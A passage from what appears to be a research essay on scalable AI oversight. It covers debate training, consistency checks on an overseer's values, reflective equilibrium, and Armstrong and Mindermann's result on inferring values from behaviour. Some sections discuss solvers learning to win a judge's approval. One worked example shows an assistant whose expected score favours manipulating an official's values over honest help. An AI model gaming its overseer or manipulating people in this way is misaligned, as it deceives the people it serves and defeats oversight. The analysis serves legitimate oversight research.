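However, the errors were mostly ones that this judge tended to miss. A person who read a few solutions would have noticed the invented praise at once. An overseer whose approval is never used in training can therefore still catch many errors, as long as it doesn't share the judge's weaknesses. This protection weakens if developers use the second overseer's opinion to choose among many trained models, because that also selects for its approval. It also helps little with the agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe, which learn from human approval and then submit their work to people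 with the same biases.

Debate training provides the best evidence that the errors need not accumulate in this way. A critic that continued to learn kept the judge's verdicts close to the truth for much longer, although nobody told either one where the judge was weak. But mathematics suits a critic unusually well, because the critic can point to a skipped step and the judge can check it. When the question is whether an honesty test predicts behaviour after release, the critic can raise a doubt, but the judge has to decide how much the doubt matters. If the judge always gives such doubts too little weight, the critic gets no reward for raising them, and training will make it less likely to do so. None of these experiments included Irving's remedy of letting the critic overwrite a small share of the judge's answers.

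Developers would also find it harder to notice failure on such questions. Without knowing the correct answers, they could still notice a critic that wins nearly every debate, but they could mistake a solver that slowly learns to get the judge's approval for one that is improving. Kenton and colleagues could tell the difference only because they had the answers.

The experiments do not address the problem of correlated evidence, because the judge decided each problem separately and nobody combined the verdicts. In principle, a critic could object that ten papers share one assumption. The judge would then have to estimate how likely that assumption is to be false. In the example above, changing this estimate from 10% to 1% would lower the estimated chance of scheming from about 2.5% to about 0.3%. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing how well agents predict sets of correlated events, and having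 non-experts use oversight methods on questions that experts can already answer.

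## Whether consistency checks can find errors in values

A developer can compare a forecast of tram passengers with later ticket sales, but no such record shows how much the loss of a tenant's home should count. The developer can still compare the overseer's answers with one another. If the city official gives opposite answers to the same question when only the wording changes, the developer can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing the right answer. How many errors in values these checks can find depends on what counts as such an error.

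### Three accounts of a mistaken value

The tram line will cost evicted tenants 30 million euros a year. The official knows this but gives the loss no weight. People who believe in moral facts may say the loss matters whatever anyone thinks of it, so the official is mistaken much as someone can be mistaken about the height of a bridge. By Irving and Askell's standard, the official is mistaken only if enough knowledge and reflection would lead them to give the tenants' loss weight. On a more modest account, the official is mistaken only if their own judgments conflict. This would happen if, for example, the official gave weight to the losses of homeowners displaced by a new road and saw no important difference between them and the tenants, but still gave the tenants' loss none.

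| What makes a value wrong | How to test the official |
|---|---|
| It doesn't match the moral facts | Moral argument, since no measurement settles the question |
| The official would give it up on reflection | Supply information, time and objections, and see where the judgment settles |
| It conflicts with the official's other judgments | Compare the official's answers |

However we define an error in values, a contradiction shows that there is one. Opposite answers can't both match the facts, and an official who noticed the conflict would probably give up one of them. But answers that never conflict may all fail to match the facts, or the official may change all of them after longer thought. Passing a consistency check therefore doesn't prove that the answers are free of error.

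### Opposite answers to one question

In the simplest check, the developer writes two versions of a question that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, gives each to a different copy of the official, and compares the answers. Copies are well suited to this because the second copy hasn't seen the first one's answer.

Psychologists have to test each wording on a separate group of people. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between a programme with a guaranteed result and a gamble. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read the same outcomes described as deaths.

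| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 that none are: 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 do: 78% |

If the groups were alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently had they read the other version. The reversal also appeared among university faculty and physicians.

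The figures show how poor these judgments were, but not which programme is better. If the certain programme is better, people were right 72% of the time with one wording and 22% with the other, an average of 47%. If the gamble is better, the average is 53%. Either way, they did about as well as a coin toss. More generally, if each question has one right answer and a judge contradicts itself on a tenth of such pairs, at least 5% of its answers are wrong. As many as 95% could be wrong, because the answers that agree may all be wrong.

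Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about that average has no reason to prefer one to the other. Such a person could choose either without making a mistake, but would be mistaken to prefer one strongly.

Asking more versions of a question and taking the majority answer doesn't settle which answer is right. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 78% of people preferred a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45. When people had only a 25% chance of reaching that choice and had to decide beforehand, 74% still preferred the $30. But when the probabilities were multiplied out, so that the choice was between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, only 42% preferred the $30. Most people preferred the $30 in two of the three versions, but a developer who added two more multiplied-out versions would get the opposite majority. Tversky and Kahneman face the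 same difficulty with their finding that people value eliminating a risk more than an equal reduction that leaves some of it. They remark that it is hard to say whether people overvalue eliminating the risk or undervalue reducing it.

Sometimes a check does show which answer is wrong. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, is better whatever happens, because it gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When 86 other people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them picked the better one. The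 check works here because everybody agrees that more money is better than less, whereas the official and the tenants have no such agreement about the value of a home.

A consistency check also requires someone to decide that two questions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean at least 200. When the questions are about values, people may disagree about whether they are equivalent. If a developer swaps tenants for homeowners in a question and the official's answer changes, the developer may see a contradiction where the official sees two different cases.

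### From single verdicts to a principle

A more demanding check is to ask the official for the principle behind a verdict and apply it to new cases. This is closely related to what the philosophers Kumar and Campbell call "consistency reasoning". In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) describe it as noticing that one has judged two cases differently although they are alike "by one's own lights", and then revising the less tenable judgment.

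Suppose the official explains the decision about the road by saying that a city should count the losses of anyone a public project forces out of their home. That principle also covers the tenants in the tram line case. The official can pass the consistency check by counting the tenants' losses, by narrowing the principle to people who own their homes, or by counting neither group's losses.

A program that makes past decisions consistent may change the correct ones. Suppose an official ignored tenants in 20 tram cases but took them into account in five road cases. If the program changes as few decisions as possible, it will change the five road cases, and the record will then ignore tenants in every case. If a developer trains a model on this record, the check will have spread the error to road cases, which the official had judged correctly.

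People might choose better than such a program, but there is little evidence about how often noticing an inconsistency changes their moral views. Kumar and Campbell rely on three papers about order effects, in which people's judgments depend on which case they read first. In one, people rated both killing somebody by direct physical contact to save five others and letting somebody die as a side effect of saving five. Reading the physical case first moved ratings of the side-effect case by half a point on a seven-point scale. Rehren and Blunden point out that this is far smaller than the change from thinking slavery just to thinking it unjust. Other researchers explain order effects without consistency reasoning, for instance as people updating on new evidence. Rehren and Blunden conclude that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress.

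Order effects are also a problem for these checks. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* reports that these effects seem especially noticeable when judgments are difficult, which is when an overseer needs amplification.

### An official who never contradicts themselves

An official might give tenants no weight in any decision, whenever and however the question is asked. Such an official would value the tram line at 100 million a year whether the question mentioned evictions, relocations or people finding new homes. If asked for a principle, the official would say that a rented home was never the tenant's to keep. If the developer applied this principle to motorways, hospitals and parks, the official would accept every result. Comparing the official's answers with one another therefore could not reveal any fault.

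A developer who chooses the more consistent overseer may choose the more prejudiced one. Suppose another official gives tenants full weight 70% of the time and forgets them otherwise. Two copies of this official contradict each other on 42% of questions about tenants (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), while copies of the prejudiced official never do. If tenants deserve full weight, the inconsistent official is right on 70% of these questions and the prejudiced one on none.

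The check can do more if the official's principle rests on a factual claim. For example, the official may say that tenants would have moved within a year anyway, but the city's records show that most stay for ten years. The official may then give weight to the tenants' interests, or may keep the verdict and find another reason for it. If the official keeps the verdict each time a reason is refuted, the verdict probably doesn't depend on any of those reasons. It may still be right, but the developer learns that the stated reasons are a poor guide to how the official will judge the next case.

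### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is a philosophical method that takes consistency checks as far as they can go. A person adjusts general principles and particular judgments to each other until they agree. In Nelson Goodman's account of inference, we accept a rule because it fits the inferences we accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to give up. John Rawls applied the method to ethics.

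Rawls starts from "considered judgments". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person makes these when they are well informed, not upset, and don't stand to gain or lose from the answer. These conditions already remove some of the official's biases by ruling out verdicts reached in a panic and verdicts that raise the price of land the official owns along the route.

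In narrow reflective equilibrium, the person looks for principles that fit their starting judgments and changes those judgments only slightly. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls favoured, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and they may give up any starting judgment. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every plausible principle and argument, so people can only approach wide equilibrium.

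Rawls would also set aside judgments people make hesitantly. Knight, who defends reflective equilibrium, rejects this filter because hesitant judgments may capture something that proves important on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who sees some appeal in equality but has little confidence in it. Without that hesitant judgment, the person has nothing to weigh against the prejudice. A majority vote among copies of an overseer, or a vote that gives confident copies more weight, suppresses hesitant judgments in the same way.

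### Coherent prejudice

Richard Brandt objected that nobody has shown that the strength of a person's starting beliefs tells us how credible those beliefs are. If it doesn't, the method may just organise the person's prejudices. In an extreme example from Kelly and McGrath, someone calmly and confidently believes that killing at random is morally required, and the standard method would accept this belief as a considered judgment.

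One remedy is to admit only justified judgments. Knight doubts that this is the right rule, and *Reflective equilibrium is enough* also argues against selecting judgments beforehand. Defenders of the method usually reply that deciding what counts as justified is part of the reflection and can't come before it. An overseer without ground truth has a more practical problem, because applying the filter requires already knowing which of the official's moral judgments are unjustified.

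Defenders instead rely on everything that wide reflective equilibrium takes into account. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that background theories, other people's beliefs and a range of activities remove enough bias and prejudice from considered judgments. On this view, the official who ignores tenants still has to consider theories on which everybody's welfare counts equally, what sociologists know about eviction, and what the tenants themselves think.

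Background theories help only if they have support of their own. Norman Daniels therefore proposed an independence constraint, which requires the theory behind a principle to have support other than the judgments that support the principle. Suppose the official defends ignoring tenants with a theory that only property owners belong to the community, and believes the theory because it explains why tenants don't count. The theory then adds no support for ignoring tenants. A developer can test for this by asking what else supports the theory, just as a reader of ten safety papers can ask whether they all rest on one assumption.

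Defenders of reflective equilibrium admit that the method has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a person with an unshakeable commitment to random killing to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who may follow every scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions. Some critics, including Peter Singer, complain that wide reflective equilibrium is nearly empty because any objection to it becomes one more thing to consider. T. M. Scanlon accepts much of this criticism but thinks it does little damage, since the method still forbids anyone to exempt a class of judgments from challenge. The emptiness is more of a problem for a developer, because a tree of copies can't finish considering every relevant argument.

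### Discrediting a judgment by its cause

A debunking argument gives a reason to doubt a judgment by explaining where it came from. Singer applies one to two well-known trolley cases. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a large person off a footbridge to stop it and save the five. He suggests that the aversion to pushing evolved because our ancestors could kill each other at close range but not by means such as diverting a trolley. He argues that how long a way of killing has existed makes no moral difference, so the aversion is no guide to what is right.

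The official's verdict might have a similar weakness. Suppose the city finds that officials who own their homes ignore tenants, while officials who rent take them into account. Unless owning a home gives special insight into how much tenants matter, the owners' verdict seems to reflect their circumstances. This argument can cast doubt on an official's verdict even if the official never contradicts themselves, which a consistency check can't do.

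Debunking has to proceed case by case, however. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* warns that a judgment that looks biased may reflect a morally relevant distinction. In its example, people's preference for saving women over men looks sexist, but men vastly outnumber women in their society and the imbalance is causing serious harm. Officials who own their homes might likewise ignore tenants because they know that a law already compensates tenants. Asking these officials about a city without such a law would show whether the law or bias explains their judgment.

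The argument also needs a premise about which causes are irrelevant, and that premise is a value judgment. Even with that premise, debunking may not show which of two answers is better. In the disease problem, the wording influences people's choice in both versions, which discredits both choices equally.

Knowing about a bias doesn't always remove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which order and framing affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced these effects. People can at least use a psychological theory to identify which of their judgments to distrust, but they still have to decide how far to correct them.

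### What copies can contribute

These replies all depend on disagreement. The wide method needs other people's beliefs, and the city could debunk the homeowners' verdict only because some officials rent. Copies of one official all have the same history, so there are no copies who grew up renting to compare them with.

A copy can still read what tenants' associations have written and present their case as well as possible. But in reflective equilibrium, an argument changes a person's views only if that person finds it convincing. If none of the official's judgments favour the tenants, the argument has no existing judgment to appeal to, and asking another copy to repeat it won't help. A sudden conversion is possible, and some philosophers want the method to allow for it, but a developer can't rely on one.

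Consistency checks are more likely to help when the official has hesitant sympathies. If each copy has a 5% chance of thinking that the tenants matter, at least one of 60 copies will probably think so. As with forgotten subquestions, collecting what the minority noticed works better than taking a vote. Here, it gives the official a chance to recognise a view they half hold.

The developer can also use copies to test how much the path of reflection matters. Rawls accepted that a person might reach different equilibria depending on where they start and how their reflection goes. A person can't reflect again from the same starting point, but several copies can each start there. The developer could give ten copies the same arguments in ten different orders. If five end up counting the tenants and five don't, there is no single answer to what the official would endorse on reflection. If all ten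 agree, the order probably made little difference, but they may agree only because they began with the same prejudice.

Real people are a better source of different starting points, and several philosophers have tried to include them in the method. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response. De-Shalit has since suggested walking through different parts of a city and asking people to join a discussion. Alice Baderin would use the public's judgments about particular cases but not their theories, partly because a philosopher's own judgments may already have changed to fit the philosopher's principles. Her version still lets the philosopher reject the public's judgments, so an official who used it could listen to every tenant along the route and give their views no weight.

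### Many values that fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour alone can't separate a person's real values from their biases. So if a developer studied everything the official does, instead of asking the official to reflect, that wouldn't be enough to tell which actions express the official's real values and which result from bias.

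They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skills and biases. If π is the person's complete behaviour (their policy), then

p(R) = π.

An observer sees π and wants to recover R. But for any behaviour and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. These descriptions of the official all predict exactly the same actions:

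| What the official values | How the official decides |
|---|---|
| The good of the city | With ordinary human skill and bias |
| The ruin of the city | With a planner that treats every goal as its opposite |
| Nothing at all | By following a fixed list of actions, whatever the goal |
| Doing exactly what the official does | By always picking the action they value most |
| Not doing what the official does | By always picking the action they value least |

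More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they also show that whatever an AI system does, there is some reward function by which it suffers at least half the maximum possible loss. Behaviour alone can't rule out that this reward function is the person's real one.

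When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists normally prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any description of the official must contain enough information to generate the official's behaviour. The last three rows of the table contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. The sensible description in the first row probably needs more information, because it must also record how far each action falls short of what the official wants. The second row is about as simple as the first, because it only adds two minus signs.

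The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a description's probability for each additional bit of program. If the sensible description were only 30 bits longer than the one in which the official values nothing, it would start out about a billion times less likely, and no observation could change that ratio because both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

Parts of this argument are less certain than the theorem. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible description is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reasonable languages don't behave like that, but they only conjecture that the sensible description is more complex. They also consider taking a program's running time into account, which doesn't solve the problem, and requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex.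 That requirement would rule out the last three rows but would probably allow other descriptions that are just as misleading.

The result also applies to the consistency checks, because an official's answers to every possible wording are part of the official's behaviour. Someone could describe the people in the disease problem as perfectly consistent by saying that they value different things when a question mentions saving than when it mentions dying. We call their choices contradictory because we assume that the wording shouldn't matter, which is very plausible but doesn't come from watching what people choose.

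### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. People must share a good many of them, since they often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes. Several candidates could be useful in oversight:

- Wording and order don't change what is valuable.
- People's choices are closer to their values when they are calm, informed and dealing with something familiar.
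- People choose better options more often than worse ones, and make their mistakes at random.
- When people say on reflection that they made a mistake, they are usually right.

Machine learning methods commonly assume that people's mistakes are random, but systematic biases violate this assumption. If an official forgets to consider tenants in nine decisions out of ten, a program that assumes random mistakes will infer that the official doesn't care about them.

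Trusting people's own reflections seems more promising, and Irving and Askell's standard requires it. If a developer assumes that officials' statements are sincere and accurate, the developer could use them to tell apart the official who forgets the tenants and the one who doesn't care, since only the forgetful official would call the omission a mistake. Without that assumption, the statements are just more behaviour, which every row of the table fits equally well.

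That assumption is only roughly true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about which choice in a puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Someone therefore has to specify the conditions for reflection, such as how long the official gets, who presents the arguments and in what order. Choosing those conditions is another normative assumption.

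An AI assistant could also exploit a standard based on what the official comes to want. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a system that can change a person's behaviour and then count the new behaviour as evidence of that person's values. Suppose the system assigns a 1% probability that the values it could instil are the official's real ones. Honest help scores 50 out of 100 under either set of values. Manipulating the official into wanting something easy scores 100 under the instilled values and 49.9 under the present ones. The expected score for manipulation is therefore 50.4, so a system that maximised expected score would choose it over honest help.

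Looking inside the decision-maker might provide further evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who plays poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning uses different information. Inspecting that reasoning would show what she wants only if its parts were labelled correctly, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. Developers have better access to an AI overseer, but they must also work out what its internal signals represent.

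In practice, a developer who makes the assumption about reflection can still learn a great deal about the official's values. But if the official has reflected under good conditions and still gives the tenants no weight, the developer must, under that assumption, treat the verdict as one of the official's values and not as a bias.

### Accuracy from agreement alone

Statisticians can sometimes measure how accurate judges are without knowing any right answers, by comparing how often each pair of judges agrees. This would meet Wei Dai's objection that nobody can measure the error rate ε on questions without an answer key.

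Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions. Let p be a judge's accuracy and s = 2p − 1 the judge's skill, so that s is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one who guesses. If judges 1 and 2 make their errors independently and agree on a share a₁₂ of questions, then

2a₁₂ − 1 = s₁s₂.

The other two pairs give s₁s₃ and s₂s₃. Multiplying s₁s₂ by s₁s₃ and dividing by s₂s₃ gives s₁². For example, if the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then s₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so s₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The other two are right 80% and 70% of the time.

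Squaring removes the sign, however, so three judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as three who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. As with the official who values the ruin of the city, resolving the ambiguity requires an assumption from outside the data. Here it is enough to know that one of the judges does better than chance.

The independence requirement is much harder to meet. Among questions with the same right answer, a judge must be no more likely to err where another judge has erred. Each judge's accuracy must also be the same on every question. A shared blind spot breaks both conditions. For example, copies of a judge might each be right 30% of the time on questions in the blind spot and 70% of the time on all others. Two copies agree on 58% of questions of either kind, so the method estimates their accuracy at 70% however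 large the blind spot is. If the blind spot covers half of all questions, their actual accuracy is 50%.

On questions of value, the method measures how closely judges follow the standard they share. Suppose three officials follow a rule that ignores tenants, but depart from it at random on 10%, 20% and 30% of questions. They agree as often as the judges in the example, so the method rates them 90%, 80% and 70% accurate. If tenants' interests should count, and ignoring them makes the rule wrong on one question in five, the officials' real accuracies are 74%, 68% and 62%.

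Adding one dissenter can make the result more misleading. Suppose a tenants' representative joins the panel and is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the officials'. The representative agrees with the officials' rule on 74% of questions, so the method rates the representative 74% accurate, below two of the three officials, even though the representative is the most accurate member of the panel. All the agreement rates still fit the assumption of independence.

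A second representative who is equally accurate and makes independent errors would expose the problem. The two representatives would agree on 82% of questions, while the method's ratings imply that they would agree on only 62%. The developer would learn that the panel contains two groups with different standards. But the same figures would arise if the officials' rule were right and the representatives shared a standard that was wrong on one question in five. The developer can't determine from the agreement rates which group to believe, so somebody still has to decide whether the tenants count.
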